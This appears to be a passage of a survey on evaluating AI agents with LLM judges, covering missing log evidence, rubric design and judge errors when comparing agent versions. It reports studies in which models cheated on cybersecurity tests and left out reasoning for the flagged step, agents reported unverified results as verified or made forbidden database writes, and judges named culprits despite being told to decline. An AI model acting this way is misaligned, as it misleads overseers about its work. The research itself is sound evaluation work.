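*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested whether five frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could identify where in a run a fault began. In its simulated workflows, one component selects a reference to the wrong record. The error becomes visible only several steps later, when another component follows the reference and updates that record. Zhu and Pu generated pairs of runs that differed only in which component made the bad selection, then blanked out the field that recorded the selection, which made the two logs in each pair identical byte for byte.

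The models found the origin in 40% to 100% of the faulty runs when the logs were complete, and in none when the field was blanked out. Since two identical logs had different right answers, no model could have averaged better than 50%. They scored zero because they nearly always named the later step at which the reference took effect. With logs in the generic format of OpenTelemetry, a common logging standard, the models still recognised almost every failed run but located the origin in at most 0.5% of them.

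The models were instructed to decline to answer whenever the evidence didn't single out one origin, which is the sensible response to such a log. When the ambiguous log was short, all five declined. When it was detailed, Claude Opus 5 named an origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max every time. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives before answering reduced the rate to zero for Claude Opus 5 and to 13.9% and 38.9% for the two GPT models, but the other two still named an origin every time. An evaluator may therefore get a normal-looking verdict with no warning that evidence is missing. The runs are synthetic and cover only one kind of fault, so these rates may not hold elsewhere.

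### Where the evidence drops out

You et al. describe all such failures as a closed-world limit, meaning that the right verdict may depend on something the judge was never given. They distinguish missing observations, such as the current contents of a file, from missing facts, such as current medical guidance. A designer who wants to repair an evaluation also needs to know at which of four places the evidence was lost, because the remedy depends on it.

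Transcripts omit evidence that was never put into words, such as a caller's silence or, in some cases, an agent's reason for acting. Better logging can't recover reasoning that a model never wrote. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in AISI's tests GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Reasoning can also be missing from the step an evaluator cares about. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes AISI tests in which some models wrote hardly any reasoning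 for the step that AISI had flagged as cheating.

Other evidence exists as text or data but is missing from the log. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) is a benchmark for working out which agent in a team caused a failure. When the logs included each agent's outputs but not its inputs, accuracy fell from 62% to 51% for naming the agent and from 28% to 16% for naming the step. Without the inputs, an agent that acted on a colleague's mistake looks much like one that made the mistake itself. Model providers also withhold some text. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed their documentation in May 2026, OpenAI returned only summaries of its models' reasoning, and several Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. The outcome can also lie outside the log. In a *VeriCUA* (2026) example, an agent recorded three video clips instead of one, and the error was visible only in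 the machine's media store. This kind of evidence is the easiest to restore, since the developer can often log more or query the system.

A third loss happens when tools shorten long runs by fixed rules to fit them into the judge's prompt. *StopLoss* (2026), which predicts whether an agent is about to fail, cuts each action to 700 characters and each tool result to 900, then removes text from the middle if the transcript is still too long. An error message in the removed text never reaches the judges. The harm varies and may be small. When Im gave a judge the full text of 120 shortened episodes, its verdict changed in only 8.

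Speech recognition introduces errors into transcripts. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that errors fell mainly on names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, and that callers who gave their phone number in exactly the requested format often had to repeat it. A judge that reads only the transcript may blame the caller for a wrong digit that the software introduced. Bogavelli and colleagues therefore tell the judge where each line came from. For systems that process speech directly, they explain in the prompt that the caller's lines are what the simulated caller was supposed to say, and that the agent may have heard something else. They also tell the judge not to mark down a clear question because the caller's answer looks odd, since the transcription of the answer is more likely to be at fault. These instructions keep the judge from treating doubtful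 lines as certain, but they don't recover the lost words.

Finally, a judge can have a complete and accurate transcript and still lack a fact about the world. You et al. give the example of a drug dose. The transcript contains the agent's full recommendation, but not the current prescribing information needed to check it. If the judge's model didn't learn the fact in training, or learned an older version, it has to judge by what sounds plausible. A designer can often fix this by putting the prescribing information into the judge's prompt.

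### What an agent was allowed to know

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) examines answers that depend on facts no model could have learned in training, such as who may read which files at a particular company. One question is whether an employee called Morgan could have known by 5 March that a customer, Acme, was likely to leave. An agent finds Acme in a report dated 12 March and answers yes. Acme was at risk, but the report didn't exist on 5 March, so it can't support the answer. To notice the error, a judge needs the report's date and the rules on what Morgan could open.

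GroundEval puts those facts into a file that a program can check: what happened when, who may read what, and where an agent must look before it reports that something doesn't exist. A person reviews the file before use. The program then scores the agent's answer and, separately, the path by which the agent reached it, using its logged searches and the documents it opened. The combined score is

S = (w₁ × answer score + w₂ × path score) × (1 − v)²

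where w₁ and w₂ are weights that add up to 1, and v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke the rules on access or dates. An agent that breaks them in half of its calls keeps only a quarter of its score, however good its answers are.

In Flynt's main example, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was asked whether anyone had created a page involving an employee called Jamie in Confluence, a shared workspace, on 2 March 2026. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and answered that there was no such page, citing a different page and a meeting as support. Flynt showed the question and the agent's written answer to two models, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, which scored it 0.90 and 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 praised the agent for checking all the Confluence activity on that date, but its only evidence was the agent's own account. GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the path 0.273. The path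 counts for 70% on questions about whether something exists, so the combined score was 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191.

The contrast is weaker evidence against text judges than it seems, because the program had the log of searches and the list of places to check, and Flynt gave the two models neither. A text judge with the same material might well have noticed that the agent never opened the page. Flynt concedes part of this, but argues that once someone has written the rules in a form a program can check, the program no longer needs a judge's opinion. That argument is persuasive for dates and permissions. Flynt also suggests that the failure is common, but the evidence is thin, because the paper works through three cases from a simulated company and reports judges' scores for only one.

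A deterministic check is also only as accurate as its rules. In another case, the agent had to decide whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The agent said yes, partly because she had attended an earlier meeting with both of them. GroundEval marked this wrong because her role gave her no access to meeting transcripts, and it counted seven breaches of the access rules. But people also learn things by talking to one another, which a rule based on document access can't take into account. Despite the seven breaches, the published score for this run, 0.230, is the same as the formula gives with no penalty.

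GroundEval also depends on the log. If a developer inserts a document into the agent's instructions instead of letting the agent retrieve it, the log doesn't show that the agent used it. Adding rules and dates supplies the outside facts but can't recover evidence that was never logged.

### How often the evidence is missing

The identical-text argument shows that a judge cannot detect some faults, but not how many. Ghafouri's unaltered runs give one estimate. Of 587 runs that the benchmark's own grader had passed, a stricter check of the steps faulted 9, or 1.5%. In each, the agent had correctly placed no order, but had not looked up the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. The same grader passed all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had deliberately removed a required laboratory check, so the figure is low because these agents rarely reached a passing result that way, not because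 the grader caught the ones that did.

In 72% of the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined, the trajectory contained a message or tool result that contradicted the agent's mistake before the failure became visible. In one run, an agent responsible for verification noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. A judge with the whole trajectory could in principle have caught most of these failures. In the gym example, a judge that saw only the final report would have read that the gyms were verified.

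## The case for deciding criterion by criterion

The final report in the gym example would have been enough to grade how clearly the agent wrote, but not whether it had verified the distances. People who hold the third view conclude from cases like this that a transcript can be adequate for one criterion and useless for another in the same run. They think designers therefore have to decide separately whether to keep each criterion, reword it, give it to another grader or drop it. Much of the support for this view comes from designers who adapted rubrics written for people in a room and recorded what they removed and why.

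### Three reasons for dropping a criterion

Some criteria, such as eye contact, don't apply to an agent that only writes, like the Denver booking agent. Speed does apply, because the Denver customer waited for each reply, but a judge can't score it from a log without timestamps. For other criteria, the relevant words are in the transcript but text judges are still unreliable, as Singh and colleagues' judges were on consent for irreversible actions.

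These reasons call for different responses. Eye contact stays off the rubric as long as the agent only writes. A developer can restore the waiting times by changing the logging. An unreliable judge may improve with a newer model or a narrower question, and a person can score the criterion in the meantime. A designer who notes only that a criterion was "unsuitable for text" won't know later whether to bring it back.

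Rating forms can blur the same distinction. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), a study of Google's medical chat system AMIE, physicians rating the consultations had a single option labelled "Cannot rate / Does not apply". The study excluded every case in which the AI or the human doctor received that mark, so its comparison doesn't separate questions that made no sense in a chat from questions the rater couldn't answer.

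### What a text-only agent can't do

In *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) set out to rank language models as counsellors. They began with professional standards for human therapists and found that some, such as observing a client's non-verbal cues, didn't apply to a text-based agent. The standards also lacked criteria for weaknesses typical of models, such as forgetting what a client said earlier or giving repetitive replies.

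To fill the gap, the researchers ran a pilot in which about 200 people held counselling sessions with several models over a month and commented on the replies as they received them. The researchers drew possible criteria from the annotated conversations, and experts screened and merged these into 12. Three concern the relationship with the client: empathy, discernment and engagement. Five concern technique: therapeutic skill, suggestions, reframing, moving the session forward and handling trauma. The other four are crisis response, ethics, diversity of replies and memory.

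Chen and colleagues also made sure the transcripts would contain the evidence. For nine of the 12 criteria, a simulated client prompts the relevant behaviour at a planned point in the session. The client may say he wishes he could talk to his dead father, which gives the counsellor an opening for the "empty chair" technique, in which a client addresses an absent person. To test memory, the client asks whether the counsellor remembers the conflict with his brother. To test whether the counsellor can move the session forward, the client stops steering the conversation for several turns. The researchers report agreement with psychologists at a kappa above 0.7. This is good evidence that these 12 criteria can be scored from text, but it can't show that they cover everything that matters in counselling.

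Choo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Clinical Chatbot Validation Using AI-Powered Evaluation*, give a reason for each item they removed. They had a chatbot act as a therapist for simulated cancer patients, and adapted ENACT, a scale of general therapeutic skills, for a GPT-4 judge that read the conversations. They kept 14 criteria and removed these:

| Removed item | Reason the researchers gave | What the reason depends on |
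|---|---|---|
| Non-verbal communication and active listening | A chatbot can't display body language | The agent |
| Therapist's self-disclosure | A chatbot has no real experiences to disclose | The agent |
| Alcohol, drug and physical problems | The patient's oncologist would need to deal with them | The scenario |
| Involvement of family or carers | All sessions were assumed to be one-to-one | The simulation |
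| Promotion of confidentiality | Conversations between chatbots were assumed to be private | The simulation |
| Assessing harm to self or others and planning a response | The simulated patients were assumed not to be violent or suicidal | The simulation |

Only the first two removals follow from the therapist being a chatbot. The reason for the first only partly justifies it, because a therapist can show active listening in writing, for instance by summarising what the patient has said. The loss is small, since another item on the adapted scale covers summarising and clarifying. The last four removals result from how the researchers set up the test. Real patients can tell a chatbot in writing that they drink too much or want to die, and a text judge could grade the reply.

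### Evidence that existed outside the text

Studies of school lessons offer an older example. In CLASS, a widely used observation protocol, trained observers watch a lesson live or on video and score it in three domains: emotional support, classroom organisation and instructional support. Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch (2023), in *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs*, scored only instructional support, using automatic transcripts from toddler and preschool classrooms. They chose it partly because it is "largely rooted in the classroom discourse". They also cited its links to children's language and cognitive development, and teachers' tendency to be weakest in it. Emotional support and classroom organisation still mattered, but the researchers expected transcripts to contain less evidence of them.

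Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch's best models reached a correlation of 0.48 with the observers' scores, close to the 0.55 that observers reached with one another. That supports their choice of domain, but dropping whole domains is a blunt method. They describe a study by Dai and colleagues that looked for negative moments, which fall under emotional support, in about 1,000 classrooms. Dai and colleagues tried facial expressions, emotion in the voice and the sentiment of the text, but the most promising method was to search for phrases such as "excuse me" and "don't talk". A designer who had dropped all of emotional support as too visual would have lost a criterion that a transcript can help to score.

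A particular judge can also fail on a criterion that depends on talk. In *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?*, Wang and Demszky (2023) chose one item from each CLASS domain as a proof of concept, without claiming that these items were the best suited to text. ChatGPT's scores correlated poorly with the observers' on all of them, including instructional dialogue, where the correlation was between −0.05 and 0.07. Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch did better on related items, but they studied a different age group, and they had a model classify one utterance at a time and then fitted the results to human scores. Wang and Demszky gave ChatGPT a whole segment and no examples. Both studies used models now long out of date, so low correlations from 2023 are a poor reason to drop a criterion today.

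Medical researchers have changed their criteria as the medium changed. For the original text-chat version of AMIE, they started with the history-taking criteria from PACES, a practical examination for British physicians. They added criteria for communicating with patients, then refined the full set with clinicians and examiners in four countries. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) used PACES items to rate chats with real patients. A judge can easily score some of these items from a transcript, such as whether the AI asked about medicines or family history. The item on patient welfare suits chats less well, because its lowest grade includes causing physical discomfort, which a chat can do only indirectly.

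Researchers added criteria for physical examination when Google's systems gained cameras and microphones. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) adapted PACES for video consultations as telePACES. They also wrote separate criteria for each case, including some for examining the patient remotely. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) added criteria for noticing visible and audible signs and for guiding a patient through an examination. Designers therefore need to reconsider which criteria apply when the medium changes.

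Some human assessors also find certain skills hard to judge, even with video. In *Assessment of communication skills using telehealth*, a 2022 survey of educators, 7 of 24 found body language harder to assess over video than in person, 5 said the same of eye contact, and 6 found verbal communication easy to assess. Another 7 found every skill easy to assess, so the difficulty also depends on the assessor.

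### Rewording a criterion

Designers can often save a criterion by replacing a broad quality with something a grader can observe. Shah and colleagues required each case-specific item to be verifiable from the recording alone. Each item also had to allow for different acceptable styles and matter clinically, meaning that omitting the step could plausibly change the assessment or treatment. The researchers described what earned 0, 1 or 2 points, tested the items with a trained patient actor, and revised any that were ambiguous, redundant or insensitive to important differences. In a back pain case, for example, the doctor had to ask about fever, chills and intravenous drug use, but a brief question was enough. The study used human graders, but a model judge needs the same precision.

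Politis, Clemente and colleagues (2023) faced a similar task in *The development of the conversation skills assessment tool*, when they assessed young autistic adults' conversations in person and in a virtual world. They took from an existing scale only the topics they could observe in both settings and measure fairly objectively, such as interruptions, speaking rate and the share of time each person spoke. Their tool has seven items, on which two teams of human coders reached kappas between 0.61 and 1.

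For AI agents, the most thorough example is *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which tests the language model inside a telephone agent. Many voice agents convert the caller's speech to text, have a language model decide what to say and which tools to call, and convert its reply to speech. *MTVA-Bench* simulates everything around the model in text, across 490 scenarios in seven languages. It doesn't grade pronunciation, tone of voice, background noise or delays, because none of these reaches the model.

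Text-based judges grade some things a caller would hear by looking for their causes in the text. The rubric has ten diagnostics, each worded as a question about something observable. One concerns whether the speech software could read the reply aloud as written. Qwen3.8-27B wrote mostly in Latin script in 43 of its 60 Hindi conversations, and a Hindi voice can't pronounce such text as intended. Another concerns whether the agent keeps the caller informed while it uses a tool. GPT-5.2 wrote no text with 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls, so the caller would have heard silence. A judge can find this fault in a transcript without sound or timestamps, but can't tell from it how long the silence would have lasted.

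Mishra and colleagues also decide for each criterion who should grade it and from which view:

| Grader | What it receives | What it grades |
|---|---|---|
| A program | Tool calls and their results | Whether the agent called the right tools, with the right values, in the right order |
| A model judge for the task | The agent's instructions, the transcript, the caller's facts and the tool record | Consent, identity checks and whether the agent's claims match the tool results |
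| A second model judge | The transcript, and the instructions only for language rules and required wording | Memory, relevance, clarity and whether the reply can be spoken |

The second judge isn't given the goal of the call or told whether the agent achieved it. Mishra and colleagues worried that a fluent conversation would influence the verdict on the task, and that knowing the outcome would influence the rating of the conversation, so they give each judge only the information it needs for its decision. More evidence can help a judge score one criterion but bias its score on another.

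The judges were tested on nine pairs of calls, with the two calls in each pair differing in one behaviour, and each call was judged three times. In the five pairs about conversation, all 15 of the judge's ratings of the faulty versions were as intended, and 2 of its 15 ratings of the clean versions were one point off. In the four pairs about the task, every label was as expected. The judges evidently respond to these faults, but blinded human raters have not yet checked the judges' scores on ordinary calls.

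### When evidence is missing from a single run

A criterion that text usually supports can still be impossible to score in a given run. Sometimes the occasion never arose. If a caller proves her identity at once, the run contains no evidence about whether the agent would have refused an unverified caller. Mishra and colleagues mark such a criterion as not applicable and leave it out of the score. For the half of their rubric that concerns the task, the score is

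S = 100 × Σ(wᵢ × rᵢ) / Σwᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and rᵢ is 1 if the agent met it, 0.5 if it partly met it and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the agent obtained consent before a charge (weight 3, met) and took down an order number with a mistake in it (weight 2, partly met). Refusing unverified callers has weight 1 and never came up. The score depends on how the designer treats that third criterion:

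| Treatment of the untested criterion | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 4 / 5 | 80 |
| Count it as failed | 4 / 6 | 67 |
| Give it half marks | 4.5 / 6 | 75 |
| Give it full marks | 5 / 6 | 83 |

In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), judges rate an agent's compliance with safeguards from 1 to 5 and must give a 5 when the scenario doesn't test any. If 80 of 100 runs test no safeguards and an agent averages 2 on the other 20, its overall average is 4.4. Compliance was the highest-scoring of the five rated qualities for all 17 models. Even the weakest, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 3.44 for compliance, compared with 1.38 for following the workflow. The researchers attribute the high scores to the rarity of outright violations, which may be right, but the default score of 5 also inflates the averages.

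In other runs the occasion did arise, but the text lacks something, and a judge may treat the gap itself as evidence. Wang and Demszky noticed that ChatGPT read meaning into the mark "[inaudible]" in classroom transcripts, in one case suggesting that a student might feel ignored. They therefore used only transcripts in which fewer than 10% of the students' contributions contained the mark.

Laskar and colleagues instruct the judge to assess the agent only on information the agent could see. Suppose a test requires the agent to mention a €15 fee that appears neither in its instructions nor in any tool result. The judge may not lower the agent's scores for workflow adherence or tool use because it omitted the fee, but it must still score task completion by the outcome and note the limitation. This separates a fault in the test from a fault in the agent, but only if the judge sees everything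 the agent saw. If a tool result did contain the fee but is missing from the log, the judge will excuse an agent that ignored it.

Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, use a neutral score for a different kind of gap. After each attempt at a task, their software queries the environment and gives the results to model judges, some of which can veto the attempt. If the software can't read the environment, the judges that depend on it abstain by giving 0.5, and the software flags the run, so that a failed query never counts as a failed task. But every judge in the reported tests depended on the environment, so a failed query would have made all the scores 0.5, and the verdict would have depended on whether the pass mark was above or below that. This hardly mattered in their tests on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps,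 where judges abstained in less than 1% of cases. A designer whose queries fail more often would do better to report those runs separately.

The strictest rule is in LangWatch's *Module scenario.judge_agent*, the documentation for an agent-testing tool. When a developer has the tool fetch the agent's execution logs, the judge must check any criterion about internal behaviour, such as a tool call or a database write, against those logs. If no logs from the agent arrive, the criterion is inconclusive and cannot pass on the transcript alone. If only some of the logs arrive, the judge may pass the internal criteria they prove and must leave the rest inconclusive. The judge still grades criteria about the conversation from the transcript. In the booking example, it could pass the agent for politeness and leave open whether the booking tool had run. Someone still has to decide whether an agent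 with inconclusive results is fit for release.

The rules from LangWatch and from Laskar and colleagues depend on the model following its instructions, but Zhu and Pu found that several frontier models named a culprit from an ambiguous log even when told to decline. A program can enforce some of these rules instead. Mishra and colleagues' software uses the scenario or the tool record to determine whether a criterion applies, and leaves the judge only the cases that these can't settle.

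### The objection that dropping criteria narrows what "good" means

Critics can object that even if each omission is reasonable, together they can shift the rubric towards whatever is easy to score. The total keeps its old name, so people who see only the total will assume that it still covers everything. On Choo and colleagues' adapted scale, for example, the judge gave the therapist chatbot an average of more than 40 points out of 42, and two human reviewers gave it about 37. Neither figure reflects how the chatbot would respond to a suicidal patient, which a hospital might well consider the most important question.

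Marking a criterion "does not apply" can also hide a value judgment. A patient whose doctor communicates only by text goes unexamined, even if it seems unfair to mark the doctor down for that. Nagda and colleagues compared video and text versions of AMIE in 100 simulated consultations, which physicians graded from recordings and transcripts. The two versions were about equally accurate in diagnosis and equally appropriate in how they managed the cases, so they would have looked equivalent if graded only on those criteria. On the full case-specific rubrics, the video version scored 83% and the text version 75%, with the largest difference in perception and examination. Leaving out examination is defensible in a comparison of medical reasoning, but not when a clinic is choosing between the two products.

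Researchers who work with video have raised the same concern about earlier text studies. Shah and colleagues argue that text-based tests can overestimate an AI's performance, because the AI is given a patient's visible signs in words and doesn't have to guide an examination. Nagda and colleagues add that such tests may underestimate physicians, who are more used to telephone and video. Both effects would favour the AI in a comparison with doctors, but they can't explain all of its advantage. The video version of AMIE also outscored physicians who consulted by video, by 83% to 68%, although the physicians had to keep their own cameras off.

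Defenders of the third view reply that keeping a criterion doesn't help if the judge has no evidence for it. A judge that reads a plain transcript can't grade how warm an agent sounded on the phone, and any score it gives creates false assurance, which is worse than an acknowledged gap. Designers can remove a criterion from the text judge's list and still keep it in the evaluation by giving it to a program, a listener or the user. Adapting a rubric can also broaden it, as when Chen and colleagues added memory and diversity of replies.

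This reply is convincing only if designers publish what they left out and limit their claims accordingly. Mishra and colleagues list the aspects of sound and timing that they don't measure and say that their results can't rank complete voice systems. They also let one judge report up to five rule violations per call that no criterion covers. These reports indicate what the rubric misses, but they don't affect the score, because penalties invented after the fact would make runs impossible to compare. The judge made between 162 and 1,051 reports per model, and the researchers confirmed all 12 that they checked.

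Leaving out a criterion matters more when developers train a model on the scores. Chen and colleagues turned their judgments of counselling sessions into a reward for further training, and the trained model beat the original by 62 wins to 25 losses. This training doesn't reward any quality missing from the list of 12, so a criterion that designers dropped only for lack of evidence needs another grader before developers train on the scores.

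## Can a text judge tell whether the task was done?

Developers who train an agent on a judge's scores mainly want to reward it for finishing its task. Text judges have done poorly at judging this so far, partly because of weak models and unclear definitions of success. They ought to do well, because the transcript lists the agent's actions and evaluators can often check the judge against a database or a set of software tests.

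### Four scores for the same episodes

Im had two agents, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, each attempt each of 90 customer-service tasks 12 times. The tasks came from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-Bench, and 50 were for an airline and 40 for a retailer. Im scored each of the resulting 2,160 episodes in four ways.

The database score is the benchmark's own. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, explains that the score requires the database to end in exactly the state that the correct actions would produce, and the agent to have told the customer every fact the task requires. It also has a model judge rate policy compliance, but gives that rating no weight.

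The text judge was GPT-4.1 mini. It read the customer's situation and the transcript, including the tool calls, and returned a pass or a fail without seeing the policy or the answer key. A variant of this judge also received the policy. A short program separately compared whether the task called for a write, meaning a change to the database, with whether the agent made one. This write check uses one item from the answer key and no language model.

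The database score failed 1,007 episodes, and the text judge passed 929 of them. The judge failed only 17 of the 1,153 episodes that the database score passed. Overall, it passed about 96% of episodes. It agreed with the database score 56.2% of the time, barely more than the 53.4% it would have reached by passing every episode unread, and kappa was only about 0.07. It agreed with itself 98.2% of the time, but two readings that each passed 96% of episodes at random would agree about 92% of the time. The judge's fails were more informative than its passes, since the database score also failed 78 of the 95 episodes the judge failed.

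The text judge passed the forbidden cancellation described earlier, but the write check failed it, as the database score did. The write check also identified the error as a write in a task that called for none. People later confirmed 11 such forbidden writes in the episodes they labelled. The text judge passed all 11, and so did the judge with the policy in its prompt.

### How the scores compare with human labels

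The two annotators labelled 120 episodes without seeing the scores. Im chose the episodes to cover different patterns of disagreement and weighted the results to represent all 2,160. The table shows how often each method matched the final human labels. The first row is a rule that always answers "yes".

| Method | Task handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about changing the database |
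|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |
| Text judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Text judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Write check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Database score | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |

Nearly all the text judge's errors on task handling were false passes, which occurred in 39.9% of all episodes, compared with 1.8% for false failures.

Always answering "compliant" beat every method on policy, though the differences were small. The compliance labels are a weak standard because the two annotators often disagreed. Kappa was 0.32 in the first round. The annotators then agreed to judge compliance by the final state and ignore missteps the agent had corrected, but kappa in the second round was still only 0.31, compared with 0.69 on task handling. The annotators were Im and a colleague at the same company, so people from outside might have disagreed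 even more. Im doesn't rank the methods on policy and suggests turning each clause of the policy into a separate check on particular events in the log.

Missing text can't explain most of the false passes. Mohammadi's reply-only judge received identical text for clean and faulty runs, but this judge could see the agent call the cancellation tool. Even when given the full text of the transcripts that had been shortened, GPT-4.1 mini still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden writes, and it passed all 11 when it also had the policy. The annotators recognised these errors from much the same material.

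The choice of judge model is a more likely explanation. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, judged all 2,160 episodes, and Im tried stronger judges only on the 120 labelled episodes. "Fully correct" in this table means the final labels were "yes" on all three questions.

| Method, with full transcripts | Agreement on task handling | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
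|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Database score | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was much better than the older models when it judged without the policy. With the policy, it caught every forbidden write but also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes as failures. It may have failed some of them for procedural slips that the annotators had agreed to ignore.

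The write check was bound to catch every forbidden write, because Im counted a write as forbidden only if the task called for no write, which is what the program tests. It can't detect a write with the wrong contents, such as a booking for the wrong date. Of the 53 episodes in which people found the decision about the database wrong, the write check caught 24 and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34. Still, a company that can say in advance which requests should lead to a write gets a cheap and reliable test for an error that the judges often missed.

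A text judge that has to approve actions before they happen can also do damage by rejecting legitimate requests. Without safeguards, the agents made writes that the task didn't call for in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail ones. Im then had GPT-4.1 mini review each write beforehand, in three increasingly strict set-ups, and found no significant reduction in such writes. In two retail episodes that Im traced, the reviewer rejected legitimate requests because it was missing text. It received only the first 800 characters of each message, and in one episode the order status it needed began at character 950. In the other, software had shortened the conversation and dropped the messages in which the customer proved her identity.

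### Why a fixed judge can misrank two versions

Developers often want to know whether a new version of their agent beats the old one, rather than its exact success rate. Using the same inaccurate judge for both versions is good enough for this only if it makes the same kinds of error equally often on each.

Suppose an agent succeeds on a share p of its tasks, and a judge accepts a share t of the successful runs and a share f of the failed ones. The success rate according to the judge is

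q = t × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (t − f) × p

If t and f are the same for both versions, the judged difference is the true difference multiplied by t − f. The judge understates the difference but still favours the better version, provided that t is larger than f. Now let p′, t′ and f′ be the values for the new version. If the judge's error rates have changed, the judged difference is

q′ − q = (t − f)(p′ − p) + (t′ − t)p′ + (f′ − f)(1 − p′)

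The last two terms come entirely from the change in the judge's errors, and they can outweigh the first. Suppose the old version solves 60% of its tasks and the new one solves 56%. The judge accepts 90% of both versions' successes, but it also accepts 40% of the old version's failures and 60% of the new version's. The reported success rates will be 70% for the old version and about 77% for the new one, so the worse version will appear about 7 points better.

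In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested whether judges' error rates change in this way. The main data came from 35 public coding agents in one family of software, with different models and settings. Each had tried to fix 250 reported problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses software tests to decide whether a patch (a change to the code) solves the problem. The judges read the problem report and the patch, but not the agent's steps or the tests.

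All three judges with nearly complete data were lenient. For the median agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66% of the failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. The rates varied widely between agents, with GPT-6 Sol accepting 2% of one agent's failures and 69% of another's. Li also found that, among failed patches for the same problems, the judges accepted those from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The same pattern appeared in eight configurations of OpenHands, another coding agent, on the same problems.

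Li tested two explanations for why better agents' mistakes might be more convincing and found support for neither. If near misses were fooling the judges, the judges should have accepted more failed patches for problems that many other agents had solved, but they accepted fewer. Li also showed the judges the agent's closing message, in case stronger agents were better at presenting their work, and acceptance of failed patches changed by no more than 1.5 points on average.

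These errors affected comparisons between versions, though less than in the invented example. The main danger on this benchmark is too much confidence in new versions. Li had each of the three judges compare 20 pairs of old and new versions, and on average they overstated the newer version's gain by 2.8 points. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, an improvement was statistically clear in the judge's scores but not in the test results. One new configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a solve rate 0.4 points lower than its predecessor's, but GPT-5 mini rated it 8.0 points better and GPT-6 Sol rated it 9.6 points better. No judge confidently favoured a version that the tests showed was clearly worse. In Li's simulations, judges with constant error rates disagreed with the tests even more often about whether a version was better, because constant errors shrink real improvements until they're hard to detect.

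Li used τ-bench to compare older agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Here the judges read the whole conversation, the tool results and the policy. On retail tasks, the Claude agent's success rate was 9.0 points higher by the database score, but one judge, GPT-6 Sol, confidently reversed the ranking and put the GPT-4o agent 17.8 points ahead. The other three judges favoured the right agent but exaggerated its lead.

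Li traced at least part of the reversal to Claude's habit of calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn, which the policy prohibited. Claude did this an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, compared with 0.5 times for GPT-4o. The database score doesn't measure this, but GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its 350 rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. GPT-6 Sol gave other reasons for the remaining two-thirds of Claude's rejected successes, so the habit may not explain the whole reversal.

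Whether GPT-6 Sol was wrong depends on what counts as success. Under Li's prompt, an agent had to follow the policy to succeed, and Claude hadn't. A customer waiting for a refund wouldn't care, but a company might if the rule prevents technical faults. Still, GPT-6 Sol, which had the policy, rejected 79% of the conversations that the database score passed. This resembles Im's result, where GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy failed most of the episodes that people considered fully correct. A designer who gives a strong judge a long policy needs to specify which breaches should fail a run.

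Correcting a judge's scores with t and f measured on the old version, for which developers already have labels, can make comparisons between versions less accurate. In the invented example, the correction raises the new version's apparent gain from 7 points to 14, although the new version is really 4 points worse. The correction removes the shrinkage but divides the effect of the changed errors by t − f, which is 0.5 here, so that effect doubles. On the coding agents, Li found that the correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

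### Does access to the environment solve the problem?

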